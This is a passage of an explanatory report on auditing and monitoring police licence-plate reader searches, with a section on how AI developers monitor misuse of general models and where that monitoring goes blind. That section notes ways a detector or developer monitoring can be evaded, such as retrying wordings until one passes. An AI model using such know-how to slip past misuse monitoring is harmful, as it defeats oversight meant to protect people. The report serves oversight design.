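If an officer searches for one plate 30 times in a night, the vendor can spot the pattern at once, but a supervisor is more likely to know whether he is looking for a kidnapper. The vendor also sees only its own network, so it may miss the pattern if an officer has logins for two vendors' systems and splits his searches between them.

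Sometimes the person monitoring the system is the one misusing it. In some towns the police chief is also the Flock administrator, so he would receive the alerts about his own searches. Milwaukee prosecutors alleged that an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating another officer's misuse of Flock had also misused it, and charged him with misconduct. A city should send any alert about an administrator's account to someone outside the department, such as the city manager or a state investigator.

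### What Flock's tool looks for

Flock introduced a monitoring tool, Audit Assistance, in April 2026. It flags searches that differ from an agency's typical usage, according to the launch announcement (Augusta CEO, *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance*, 2026). Flock won't disclose the tool's exact criteria but has described several of the patterns it flags. Techlicious also mentions searches for one plate under several case numbers.

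| Pattern | What Flock offers | Optional or required | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated searches for one plate | Audit Assistance flags them | Optional since April 2026; required by the end of the year | A long investigation |
| Searches off duty or in bursts at night | Audit Assistance flags them | Optional since April 2026; required by the end of the year | A night shift or an emergency call-out |
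| No case number | The search form can demand one | Optional since July 2025; required by the end of 2026, with an exception for emergencies | An urgent search before anyone has opened a case |

In early August, about a quarter of agencies had turned on Audit Assistance. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, put the figure at more than a third on 13 August. He told the Post that Flock had waited to make the tool compulsory because he hoped local lawmakers would require the optional features. He also promised that Flock would automatically suspend users whose activity met preset criteria, though the Post reported that the company was still considering this.

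Police have credited the tool with several discoveries. Flock said that a department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after it flagged signs of misconduct. Croft (2026) reports in *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* that Savannah dismissed six police employees after an alert and an internal investigation. The tool can evidently find real misuse, but these cases don't show how many of its alerts are wrong or how much misuse it misses. The ACLU objects in *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* that nobody has independently evaluated the tool and that Flock says only that identification of misuse "went up". Flock could run the tool on the old logs of officers who were later convicted and publish how many searches each had made before the first alert.

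Comparison with an agency's typical usage works poorly when misuse is common there, because the misuse will look normal. A fired officer in Niceville, Florida, told the Post that "pretty much everybody" there used the system improperly. His chief replied that an audit had found only one offender. If the officer was right, a tool that learned from Niceville's searches might have missed most of the misuse. Comparing officers with others in the same job at many agencies would help, and Flock has the data to do it.

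A missing case number is a useful warning only where officers normally enter one. In Joplin, Missouri, an advocacy group found that less than 3% of searches were linked to a criminal case, so an alert for every missing number would have flagged almost every search. The reasons officers enter for their searches can also be uninformative. The Institute for Justice found that one officer in Norfolk, Virginia, had repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody had noticed. A Wisconsin officer accused of tracking his girlfriend gave a more plausible reason, labelling his searches "welfare" checks, according to the criminal complaint.

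Flock argues that publishing the criteria would help officers avoid detection. That is a fair concern, since an officer who knew that ten searches for a plate triggered an alert could stop at nine. But a department that doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether a month without alerts means good conduct or a weak detector. Flock could show the criteria in confidence to an independent tester, who would publish only the error rates.

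The Savannah case also shows why people must investigate alerts. Auditors found 983 searches for 97 plates in six states on one officer's account, according to IBTimes UK's *Savannah Police Officer Fired for Giving Flock Login to ICE Agent Husband*. The officer told investigators that her husband, an immigration agent, had run most of them. He said every name was one of his agency's targets, so the searches may have had a law-enforcement purpose, even though Savannah did not share its data with his agency. The log recorded only her account, and investigators learned who was using it by interviewing the couple.

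Simple checks can catch some misuse. Croft reports that a former sheriff's employee in Effingham County, Georgia, allegedly used the department's system more than 60 times in the three weeks after leaving the job. Comparing each day's logins with the current staff list would have caught this on the first day.

### Ninety real alerts among 10,089

If misuse is rare, even an accurate detector will raise mostly false alerts. Suppose officers run 1,000,000 searches, of which 100 are improper, and a detector catches 90% of the improper searches and wrongly flags 1% of the proper ones. It will catch 90 improper searches and miss 10, but it will also flag 9,999 proper ones. Reviewers will get 10,089 alerts, and fewer than one in 100 will be real. At five minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take one full-time reviewer about 21 weeks.

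A department can rank the alerts and review the most suspicious first, or review only searches that show two warning signs. In the table, which uses invented but plausible figures, ranking puts half of the real alerts in the top 5%. The second sign appears in 80% of the real alerts and in either 2% or 20% of the false ones.

| Method | Alerts to review | Real ones among them | Share real | Time at five minutes each |
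|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every alert | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| Review the top 5% by rank | 504 | 45 | 9% | 42 hours |
| Require a second sign, in 2% of false alerts | 272 | 72 | 26% | 23 hours |
| Require a second sign, in 20% of false alerts | 2,072 | 72 | 3.5% | 173 hours |

The last two rows differ because some warning signs tend to occur together in honest work. A homicide detective on the night shift may search for one plate many times at 3 a.m. Flagging repeated searches only when they happen at night therefore clears fewer honest officers than it seems to. Adding a sign with a different cause, such as a plate registered at the officer's former address, helps more. But that check requires the department to combine search logs with personal information about its staff, which police unions may oppose.

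Counting alerts by officer can help even more, because people who misuse the system often do it repeatedly. Suppose 1,000 officers each ran 1,000 of the searches, and four of them ran all 100 improper ones, 25 each. Honest officers would get about 10 false alerts each, and fewer than one in 20,000 of them would get 25 or more. Each of the four would get about 32 alerts on average. A reviewer who examined only officers with at least 25 alerts would usually find all four and rarely anyone else.

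In practice, false alerts aren't spread so evenly among officers, so the reviewer should compare detectives with detectives and patrol officers with patrol officers. This method would also miss an officer who looked up his neighbour twice, so departments still need to check some ordinary-looking searches.

Nobody knows whether 100 in a million is a realistic rate of misuse. In Lufkin, Texas, one officer allegedly searched for his former girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times. In a department like that, most alerts could be correct. An agency should record how many of its alerts turn out to be correct and adjust the detector, rather than rely on a vendor's assumption about how rare misuse is.

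### What the developer of a general model can see

Flock keeps a log of searches, but the developer of a general AI model receives requests of every kind. Developers usually monitor these requests with automated classifiers, which score prompts and answers for signs of forbidden use. Staff can then review suspicious accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that the company looks at patterns of behaviour rather than isolated requests, because a request to translate a text or modify some code may be innocent or part of a larger abuse.

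OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) gives an example of what this monitoring can find. It describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI called "Peer Review". The users wrote in Chinese and were active during mainland Chinese business hours. They used ChatGPT to draft sales pitches for a tool that they claimed sent Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in the West. One account also used ChatGPT to debug code apparently meant to run the tool. OpenAI banned the accounts.

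By October 2025, OpenAI had banned another user who wanted promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. It also banned someone, probably connected to a government body, who asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records. The system would have warned the authorities when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the surveillance itself, and OpenAI couldn't confirm whether any government had used either tool.

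OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes another banned group, whose wording resembled that of China's public security system. Its users asked for a system to collect posts by "key persons" and send risk alerts. The model gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it. OpenAI's next bans, in August and October 2026, were for influence operations rather than surveillance, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* and CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

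After a company bans a user, the project may continue with another company's model. The "Peer Review" code referred most often to Llama, a Meta model that people can download and run on their own computers, and OpenAI couldn't tell whether anyone had deployed the tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. He later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. OpenAI banned the account, but it had this evidence only because he returned to ChatGPT.

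These cases are weak evidence that a developer would catch a police customer misusing its model. OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and the users involved had described their plans openly. The accounts also appeared to come from China, where OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models, so banning them put no government contract at risk. An American police department would be a paying customer, and could describe an improper search in the same words as a proper one.

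### Where the developer sees little or nothing

Some contracts and installations further reduce what a developer can see. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer agrees not to keep prompts and answers after processing them. A classifier may still score each request as it arrives, but investigators can't go back over a month of requests to find a pattern. If an officer asks about a different member of one family each week, each request may look harmless on its own.

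Other customers reach the model through a cloud reseller, a company that rents out models made by others. The reseller may process the requests on its own servers, and the developer may receive little more than billing information. Monitoring then depends on what the reseller can and will do. Cloud companies don't always know how customers use their services. Microsoft, for example, learned from the press that an Israeli military unit was using its cloud for surveillance.

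The vendor of a report-writing tool may send requests from hundreds of police departments to the developer or reseller through a single account. If the vendor doesn't separate the users, one officer's odd requests are hard to notice among thousands of ordinary reports. The vendor can attach a coded number to each user's requests, so that the developer can spot a pattern without learning the officer's name. The developer would then report the number to the vendor, and the vendor would tell the department whose it was.

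When a model runs on a police department's own servers, or on a classified network with no outside connection, the developer normally can't see how it is used unless the customer sends records back. The developer can train the model to refuse some tasks, but it won't know how often users attempt them or succeed. OpenAI can monitor use more easily under its cloud-only agreement with the Pentagon. But its staff would need security clearances to read classified requests, and secrecy rules could stop them from telling anyone outside government what they found.

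### Whether a developer should read police queries

Police have good reasons to want these blind spots. An officer who uses a model to summarise an interview may enter a rape victim's account, an informant's name or the address of a suspect whom police plan to arrest the next day. If the developer stores the text to check for misuse, its employees can read it, hackers can steal it and a court can order the company to hand it over. The people named in the text never agreed to this. But a developer that reads nothing must rely on the police to report their own misuse.

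Aggregate statistics would reveal less. The vendor could tell the developer how many requests included a photograph of a face, or how many users made requests outside their shifts. Totals can show that a whole department is using a product for a forbidden purpose, but they rarely expose one person's misuse. The Braselton chief's 600 searches would be only 0.06% of a million searches. Breaking the totals down by officer would make him easier to find, but would also reveal more about honest officers' investigations.

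The developer could instead supply a detector that runs on the operator's or vendor's servers and sends out only a result, such as "12 alerts, all reviewed", so the sensitive text would stay on those servers. But the operator could switch the detector off, run an old version or mark every alert as reviewed. Regular signed reports that include the software version would make it harder to switch the detector off unnoticed, but they wouldn't show whether the reviews were honest. A dishonest administrator with a copy of the detector could also test different wordings until one went undetected.

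Alternatively, the developer could see a request only when it triggers an alert. With the error rates in the earlier example, the developer would read 9,999 proper requests to find 90 improper ones. Requiring a second warning sign could cut the proper requests to about 200, but the system would then miss 28 of the 100 improper ones instead of 10. The system could first disclose only the time, the coded user number and the type of alert, and release the text once an inspector outside the police approved. This protects victims better, but it takes longer, and the inspector has to decide whether to release the text without hearing from a developer who has read it.

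Plate-reader vendors already hold every search, so the developer of a general model doesn't need to see them. For report-writing software, the best compromise is probably a detector on the vendor's servers that alerts an outside inspector. Unlike the developer, the inspector can compare an alert with the case file, and fewer companies would hold the victim's words. The developer would still need a way to learn of serious or repeated breaches to enforce its own usage policy.

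## Auditing agencies and vendors

Monitoring software flags unusual searches, so it tends to miss improper ones that look ordinary. If an analyst searches for a murder suspect's car in the afternoon, few detectors will raise an alert, even if she is doing it for an agency that has no right to the data. An audit can catch the search because it compares records, settings and results with a stated rule instead of with normal usage. An audit usually comes months later than an alert would, but somebody outside the police department and the vendor can carry it out.

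### How to run an audit

1. State the rule so that a search can clearly break it. "Use was appropriate" is too vague to test, but "nobody searched our cameras for an agency outside California" is specific enough.
2. Get the logs and settings from a source that the audited body does not control. An auditor of a police department should take the log from the vendor. An auditor of the vendor should compare its log with copies that customers saved earlier.
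3. Choose a sample that suits the number of searches and the kind of misuse, and write down the method.
4. Follow each sampled search to its outcome. The auditor opens the case file, confirms that the officer was working on the case, and finds out what the search returned, who received the result and whether police stopped anybody because of it.
5. Publish the rule, the method, the size of the sample and the findings, without names or plate numbers.
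6. Check the remedy a few months later by testing the same rule on new searches.

Police in Redwood City, California, at first missed unauthorised searches of their plate-reader system because they checked the department's own settings instead of those of the vendor, Flock. On 7 May 2026 their chief, Kristina Bell, told a local news site that the city had seen no evidence of unauthorised agencies using its plate readers. She later called the check the "wrong approach" (The Almanac, 2026). Staff then wrote a program to examine all 10,192,450 records since April 2023 and found 99 unauthorised searches. Of these, 96 occurred because Flock had wrongly classified some agencies as Californian police. Flock itself had run the other three as product demonstrations, without the department's permission.

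Bell's staff could not determine the outcome of the 99 searches. Flock thought it highly unlikely that any had returned a picture from Redwood City, but the department could not verify the vendor's assessment of its own system.

Publishing an audit can expose information the agency meant to hide. Alameda, California, published its yearly audit with officers' names and search terms blacked out, but anyone could select and copy the hidden text. City staff fixed the file in May 2026, according to The Morning Bun's *Auditing access to "cloud-based" automated license plate readers is hard* (2026).

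An audit in San Diego found that the reasons officers gave for their searches met department policy but lacked detail. A January 2024 order therefore required officers to enter a case or incident number and link each search to a specific crime (San Diego Police Department, *Revised Annual Report*, 2025). To check compliance, the next auditor has to count the searches made since the order that lack a number.

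### Who should do it

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency itself | Its log, case files and staff; little about outside agencies' cases | Weak, because the chief answers for the result | San Francisco, Pasadena |
| An inspector general or city auditor | Usually the same files, and vendor records if the contract allows | Stronger, if the auditor does not report to the chief | Los Angeles, Austin |
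| A state official or audit office | Several agencies and their vendors | Strong towards the police, though an elected official may want a headline | Illinois, Queensland |
| A civil grand jury | Policies and audit papers from every agency in a county | Strong, but it can only recommend changes | San Mateo County |
| Researchers and journalists | What agencies release under public-records laws, usually without case files | Strong, though some campaign against the cameras | Washington State, Redwood City |

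The police department has the best access but also the most to lose from a bad result. Outsiders have less at stake, but they often can't get the records they need. Journalists in Redwood City reviewed hundreds of thousands of searches and spotted several that looked suspicious. Bell defended each one when they asked her about it, and the journalists had no case files to check her answers against. Agencies can also refuse to release a log at all, as five cities in Washington State did.

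An outside auditor can also examine the department's own audits. *Is Our Flock of ALPR Cameras Properly Tended?* (2026), by San Mateo County's civil grand jury, a watchdog panel of 19 citizens, compares the practices of all 17 local agencies that use plate readers with state law and the agencies' own policies. It covers more than 500 plate readers. Cartwright's *Grand jury finds many police agencies aren’t following their own policies* (2026) reports that the jurors found many of the required policy documents deficient and called the agencies' audit materials "inconsistent in scope and rigor". The jurors praised four agencies for transparency and good audits. If only one agency audited well, the other 16 might still miss a problem that affected all 17, unless that agency shared its findings.

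### San Francisco's 299 searches

*26-011 ALPR Data Searches*, a notice from San Francisco's police chief, forbids department members to run license plate searches at the request of federal or out-of-state agencies, even when the members serve on a joint task force. But the notice binds only the department's own members, and the department shares its plate data with 319 other California agencies.

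The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center (NCRIC), through which police agencies exchange information, was one of the bodies with access to San Francisco's data. In May 2026, during a routine audit, city staff noticed that some searches under NCRIC's access referred to federal and out-of-state agencies. They found 299 such searches over roughly a year, or 0.005% of all searches of the city's data in that time, which implies a total of about 6 million.

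When San Francisco complained about these searches, it learned that NCRIC had let the Western States Information Network (WSIN), a federally funded intelligence-sharing group in Sacramento, use its access at night. *San Francisco Police Cuts Off Proxied License Plate Queries* (Zhou, 2026) reports that WSIN's analysts ran the searches for about three dozen agencies, including the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Internal Revenue Service and the federal firearms bureau. The San Francisco Police Commission's *June 17, 2026 Regular Meeting* (2026) records WSIN's explanation that its analysts did not know California law prohibited this.

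Most of the reasons given for the searches would have looked proper to a reviewer who did not know who wanted the results. The list seen by Mission Local (2026) included homicide, kidnapping, drug trafficking, theft and poaching. The police found no search that mentioned immigration enforcement or reproductive rights, and neither ICE nor the Department of Homeland Security was among the agencies. ICE could still have obtained results indirectly, because the Internal Revenue Service had agreed in 2025 to share data with it.

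The police chief, Derrick Lew, cut off NCRIC's access and reported the searches to the city's Police Commission on 17 June. He could not say how much information had leaked. KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026) quotes him as saying the department did not know which searches had produced a hit.

Each search also covered the networks of 531 to 763 other agencies, so the 299 searches should have left roughly 159,000 to 228,000 entries in other agencies' logs. Lew said his department was the first and only one to discover the problem. San Francisco made this claim while defending its cameras, but the reports of the affair name no other agency that had noticed.

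Flock replied that nothing in its system had failed. Its spokesman, Paris Lewbel, said authorised users at a Californian agency had made the searches. KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* also quotes him as saying that the audit logs "are exactly what enabled SFPD to identify the issue". San Francisco did need a log to find the searches, but it had to ask NCRIC who had made them. And if Lew is right, the same evidence was in more than 500 other logs for up to a year, and nobody acted on it.

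The audit also covered only searches from 1 May 2025 onward, too short a period to settle how far the city's data had spread. Brian Hofer, who runs the privacy group Secure Justice and plans to sue the city again, counts more than 1.7 million searches by 3,841 agencies outside California in 2024 and 2025. He therefore rejects the department's statement that no federal or out-of-state agency "ever" had direct access. EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union had complained to the department in September 2025 that it had not explained how outsiders got access or how it would keep them out.

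### Why a random sample would probably have missed them

If a share p of all searches is improper, the chance that a random sample of n searches includes at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In San Francisco p was 0.00005. The last column of the table allows five minutes to check each search.

| Searches sampled | Chance of finding at least one violation | Time to check them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05% | 50 minutes |
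| 500 | 2.5% | 42 hours |
| 5,000 | 22% | 417 hours |
| 60,000 | 95% | 5,000 hours |

An auditor who read 500 searches a year would find one of these violations about every 40 years on average. To be 95% sure of finding one in a single audit, she would need to read about 60,000 searches, which would take two and a half years of full-time work. In Redwood City, where about one record in 103,000 was improper, she would need to read about 308,000 for the same confidence. These figures also assume that she would recognise a violation, but she could not tell from "homicide" in the reason field that the request came from another state.

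The arithmetic also bears on Lew's claim. If 531 other agencies had each carefully read 500 random searches, and violations were as rare in their logs as in San Francisco's, about 13 agencies would have found one. If none did, most of the agencies probably read far fewer searches, or read only their own officers' searches.

Auditors looking for rare misuse therefore have to choose where to look:

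- By reason, they can search the text for the names of federal agencies and other states, or for words such as "assist".
- By user, they can pick out accounts that search at odd hours or look up the same plate repeatedly.
- By outside agency, they can start with those that serve members in several states or run searches for other bodies.

Suppose 20,000 night-time searches of San Francisco's data came through NCRIC's access (an invented number). If all 299 violations were among them, about 1.5% of those searches would be improper. A random sample of 200 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation, and checking the sample would take about 17 hours instead of 5,000.

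Selecting searches by agency alone may leave an auditor with too many to read. Redwood City Pulse found that NCRIC searched the city's database almost 800,000 times in two weeks of January 2025. An auditor would have to narrow a group that large further, by hour or by the text of the reason given for each search.

A targeted search finds only what the auditor thought to look for. If a WSIN analyst typed "homicide" and left out the requesting agency's name, a search for agency names would miss that entry. San Francisco's count of 299 may therefore be too low. A sensible audit combines a targeted search with a random sample of everything else, because the sample can reveal a common problem that nobody expected.

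### What a clean audit can establish

In March 2026, auditors reported no evidence that police in Pasadena, California, had misused Flock's system. Pasadena Now's *Audit Finds No Misuse of Pasadena Police Flock License Plate Reader System* (2026) says that the searches the auditors reviewed had legitimate purposes, that the system logged every search, and that no federal agency accessed the city's data during the audit period.

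How reassuring that is depends on how many searches the auditors read and how they chose them. If they read 500 chosen at random and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of all searches were improper. That would rule out officers routinely looking up their friends, but not one officer doing it 20 times in 10,000 searches. The sample would provide almost no information about violations as rare as San Francisco's.

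Alameda's audits establish much less. The city's policy requires a random check of at least ten searches a year, so police checked ten of 1,637 in 2024 and ten of 10,413 in 2025. Ten clean results are consistent with up to about 26% of searches being improper, or some 2,700 in 2025. The Morning Bun, a local blog, calls the audit a good-faith effort but "ceremonial". Its criticism of the fixed number is fair, but the number of searches checked matters more than their share of the total, so ten was already too few in 2024.

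Even a large sample will not expose false reasons unless the auditor compares at least some of the searches with the case files.

Pasadena's finding about federal agencies is also narrower than it sounds. San Francisco's police could say that no federal agency had direct access during the year they audited, while WSIN was running searches for federal agencies. Before relying on a clean audit, a city council should ask how many searches the auditors read, how they picked them, and whether they looked for searches that one agency had run for another.

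### Twelve agencies in Illinois

Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias, whose office registers the state's vehicles, sampled agencies instead of individual searches. In June 2025 his office announced that it would examine Flock data sharing at 12 local police agencies, according to the television station WAND. In August he announced that Flock had let Customs and Border Protection use cameras on Illinois roads. He ordered Flock to shut off the access, according to his office's statement in Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias’ Audit Finds License Plate Reader Company in Violation of State Law*.

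A sample of 12 can work well when the fault lies with the vendor. If Flock had opened every Illinois agency's cameras to the border agency, the auditors could have found out from any one of them. If a tenth of agencies had the problem, 12 chosen at random would include at least one of them 72% of the time. If one agency in 100 had it, the chance would fall to 11%. The audit was therefore a good way to detect a widespread fault, but it could not show that the state's other agencies had no problems.

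Flock denied breaking Illinois law. But Biometric Update's *LAPD’s withdrawal from Flock exposes deeper failures in camera oversight* reports that the company admitted to weak controls in its federal trials. It had not given federal users distinct enough permissions in places that restrict immigration searches.

The legal disagreement arises because Illinois prohibits sharing plate data for certain purposes, including immigration enforcement, while the audit's main finding concerned who had access. Giannoulias called the sharing a clear violation, but Illinois Times reports the counter-argument that the border agency may have been investigating human trafficking or something else unrelated to civil immigration enforcement. To prove a forbidden purpose, his auditors would have had to trace particular searches to federal case files, which a state official cannot easily obtain. This gives legislatures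 another reason to restrict who may search the data as well as the purposes they may search it for.

Giannoulias extended the audit beyond Flock. Within weeks, his office found that police in Forest Park had given the border agency access through a Motorola Solutions system, according to Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias' Audit Uncovers Forest Park Police Department Sharing License Plate Reader Data*. Motorola helped the village turn off that access. A town that switched from Flock to Motorola to avoid federal searches could have had the same problem.

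### Queensland's roadside cameras

The Australian state of Queensland uses AI cameras to catch drivers who hold a phone or don't wear a seatbelt. Acusensus developed the cameras, which were first deployed in July 2021, according to iTnews' *Qld AI traffic cameras flagged over missing ethical checks*. The state's auditor-general, who reports to parliament, reviewed the programme in *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (Queensland Audit Office, 2025).

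The contractor owns and manages the cameras and the AI. Its staff are the first people to look at a suspected offence, after software crops the picture to protect privacy. They send likely offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two officials review each one before the state issues a fine.

| Stage in 2024 | Who decides | Number handled | Share sent on or fined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of images | AI | 208.4 million | 1.3% |
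| First human review | Contractor's staff | 2.7 million | 5% |
| Second human review | Two state officials | 137,000 | 83% |
| Fines issued, including some later withdrawn | | 114,000 | |

State officials rejected about 23,000 of the cases that both the AI and the contractor had passed. They may have rejected some for reasons other than a mistake about the phone or seatbelt, but the number is large enough to justify their review. The contractor's staff also discarded about 95% of what the AI flagged before any official saw it. An audit of fines alone would miss those decisions, so auditors should also sample the discarded cases to see whether the contractor applies the same standard to everyone.

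The Department of Transport and Main Roads, which holds the contract, audits the AI's results against human assessments every week and reviews performance targets with the contractor every quarter. The auditor-general considered the programme's management well placed to oversee its risks. But the department had not carried out the full ethical risk assessment that state policy has required since September 2024, or checked whether its arrangements complied with that policy. It also kept no central list of the AI systems it was using or developing, so nobody could tell which other systems needed the same scrutiny.

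The audit examined whether the right controls existed, rather than rechecking a sample of fines to see how many were wrong. Queensland could have good controls on paper and still fine innocent drivers. Smy reports in *Victoria's AI road cameras under fire in damning audit* that the auditor-general in Victoria, another Australian state, looked more closely at the results of similar cameras. That audit could not establish that the cameras had improved road safety, and it found inaccurate data and privacy breaches in how images were stored.

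Queensland handled publication better than most of the American cities. The auditor-general published the departments' responses, in which they accepted all seven recommendations. The department in charge of AI policy gave target dates in 2026 for its share of them, which Parliament can use to check its progress. A parliamentary committee held a public briefing on the report a month after it appeared.

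### The searches Bluffton cannot follow

Bluffton, a South Carolina town with about 50 plate readers, does more auditing than most agencies. Civilians audit its officers' searches every quarter, and software flags irregular searches to supervisors. DeFlock The USA's *Bluffton Audits Its Own Searches. It Cannot Audit the Other 4,000 Agencies* (2026) points out that both checks cover only the town's own accounts.

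The figure of 4,000 in that title comes from a rural county in North Carolina, not from Bluffton. Five months of the county's logs contained 6,389,309 searches by 4,129 agencies. Police in Houston, more than 1,200 miles away, made 327,222 of them. In a sample of 300,000 searches, about 84% covered more than 1,000 camera networks at once. Bluffton's numbers may differ, but in any town that joins a national sharing arrangement, outside agencies will probably run most of the searches of its cameras.

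A log of outside searches normally identifies at least the agency, as the North Carolina records did, so the campaign site's claim that Bluffton's auditors cannot name the people behind these searches is slightly overstated. But Bluffton cannot open a Houston case file or question or discipline a Houston detective. Bluffton could pick 50 outside searches each quarter and ask the agencies for proof that the cases exist, but Houston would have little reason to answer unless the sharing agreement required it.

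Mutual auditing is also impractical in a network of this size. If each of the 4,129 agencies audited all the others, that would take about 17 million audits. One central body, or a few state bodies with a common standard, could audit every agency once with 4,129 audits.

Audits under the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) already work roughly this way, with an outside auditor at each level. The FBI checks each state's lead agency every three years, and the lead agencies check local departments. Under the clause reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Triennial Compliance Audits*, the FBI also examines a sample of local agencies itself, can return sooner if it finds violations, and can inspect contractors' premises without warning.

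A similar arrangement for plate readers might have caught the problem in San Francisco earlier. An auditor at NCRIC would have asked for a list of everyone using its access, and WSIN should have been on it. One visit would have protected hundreds of agencies, which could not see NCRIC's arrangements from their own logs. CBS News estimates that more than 300 Californian agencies use plate readers (*Audit shows San Francisco police Flock license plate camera data accessed*). A state unit doing about two audits a week could visit each of them every three years.

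A state would need to change the FBI's audit model before copying it. Police Chief Magazine's *CJIS Security Policy Modernization* explains that FBI audits concentrate on whether security controls exist and work. Under the *DOJ CJIN Audit Policy*, the Department of Justice's own audits of agencies that use these systems also test whether individual users comply. A plate-reader audit should do the same by checking a targeted sample of searches.

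The auditor must also say which version of the rule she is applying, because the same practices can pass under one version and fail under another. Knox Systems' *The Complete CJIS Compliance Checklist for Agencies and Vendors* (2026) notes that FBI auditors will use version 5.9.5 of the CJIS policy until the end of March 2027, although the FBI has since issued versions 6.0 and 6.1.

Three years is also a long time between audits. If a department deletes its search logs after six months, an auditor who comes every three years can examine only the last six months of searches. Auditors should visit agencies that run searches for others, such as NCRIC and WSIN, every year, and all agencies should have to keep their logs until an auditor has examined them.

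## Suspending users, agencies and vendors

An audit that finds improper searches protects people only if someone acts on it. Responses range from a changed setting to a criminal trial, and the table lists them roughly from mildest to strongest.

| Response | Who can order it | How fast it works | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a setting | The agency's administrator, or the vendor for all customers | Minutes | Data that outsiders have already copied |
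| Retrain | The head of the agency | Days or weeks | Officers who knew the rule and broke it |
| Suspend a user | A supervisor or administrator; the vendor, by locking the account | Minutes | The user's other logins, and colleagues willing to search for him |
| Suspend an agency | Any agency that shares data with it; the vendor | Minutes, once somebody decides | Results in its case files, and access through a partner |
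| Disable a function remotely | The vendor or developer | Minutes, though the decision may take weeks | Exported data, trained staff and rival suppliers |
| End the contract | The council or the head of the agency | Often 30 days on paper, and months for the hardware | Cameras on poles, and copied data |
| Prosecute | A prosecutor | Weeks or months to a charge, often over a year to a verdict | The weak supervision that allowed the misuse |
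| Fine | A regulator or court | Months or years | The product, and sometimes a vendor abroad that doesn't pay |

The strongest responses are mostly slow, so an agency often needs a fast one to stop the harm and a slower one to punish the misuse. The slower one also requires more proof. A strange pattern in the log is enough to lock an account for a day, but not to dismiss an officer. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *3 Georgia sheriff's deputies arrested for stalking, misusing Flock* (2026) describes deputies in the Macon area who lost access to the system during an internal investigation.

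Flock plans to lock flagged users out automatically until an administrator reviews their searches, according to WHMI's *Flock Safety Instituting New Privacy Measures in Response to Backlash* (2026). In a department that ran a million searches a year, a detector with the error rates in the earlier example would cause about 28 lockouts a day. Nearly all would hit honest officers, and a tired administrator would soon unlock accounts without reviewing the searches. Requiring two warning signs before a lockout would reduce the number of false ones.

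Closing one account may not end a suspended user's access. A police officer in Polk County, Georgia, allegedly misused the Flock system of another department, Cedartown's, which she could use as a member of a drug task force, according to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Former Polk County Police Officer* (2026). Closing every account her own department controlled would not have ended that access. An agency that suspends somebody should therefore ask the vendor for a list of all accounts in that person's name and alert any task force the person serves on.

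Suspending an outside agency works best when a few agencies cause most of the trouble. Biometric Update reports that the Border Patrol ran 3,703 of the roughly 7,100 immigration-related searches in Dayton's log, and a sheriff's office in Lowndes County, Georgia, ran 779. Suspending those two would have stopped 63% of the searches. At least 138 other agencies ran the rest, about 19 each on average, so the city needed to change the sharing setting to stop those.

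Retraining suits people who misunderstood a rule, such as the Sacramento analysts who said they had not known California's law. It is unlikely to change an officer who types a false reason, since he evidently knows he needs a valid one.

### Five former officers in Albany, Georgia

In June 2026 an internal audit in Albany, Georgia, found that police officers had used Flock data for purposes unrelated to law enforcement. On 25 June the department asked the Georgia Bureau of Investigation to investigate, and the bureau arrested five former officers on 6 July, according to its *GBI Arrests Five Former Albany Police Department Officers* (2026). The five face a total of 21 counts of misusing plate data, with between one and 11 counts each. Each also faces one count of violating the oath of office, a felony in Georgia that carries one to five years in prison.

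Accounts of the dismissals differ. CBS News' *5 Georgia officers fired, arrested for misusing access to city's Flock cameras* says that the department fired all five after the audit found serious violations. Blaze Media's *FIVE police officers FIRED and charged after allegedly abusing Flock surveillance system* (2026) cites a department statement that three lost their jobs over the Flock allegations and two over unrelated violations that came up in the investigation. State agents charged all five with misuse.

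The bureau planned to send its file to the district attorney once it finished investigating. By the end of November 2026 there was no public report of an indictment, a plea or a trial, so the allegations remain unproven. The bureau has not said why the officers wanted the data, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge what punishment would fit.

The charges an officer faces can depend more on local law and the prosecutor than on the number of searches. WXXI News' *Albany County Sheriff's investigator searched Flock cameras for ex's car 3,000 times* (2026) reports that a former sheriff's investigator in Albany County, New York, faces two misdemeanour charges. She allegedly ran more than 4,000 improper searches, about 3,000 of them for her former girlfriend's car. FOX 32 Chicago's *Former Chicago-area officers charged over alleged misuse of Flock cameras* reports that a former West Chicago,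 Illinois, officer faces a count of official misconduct, a felony, over a single search.

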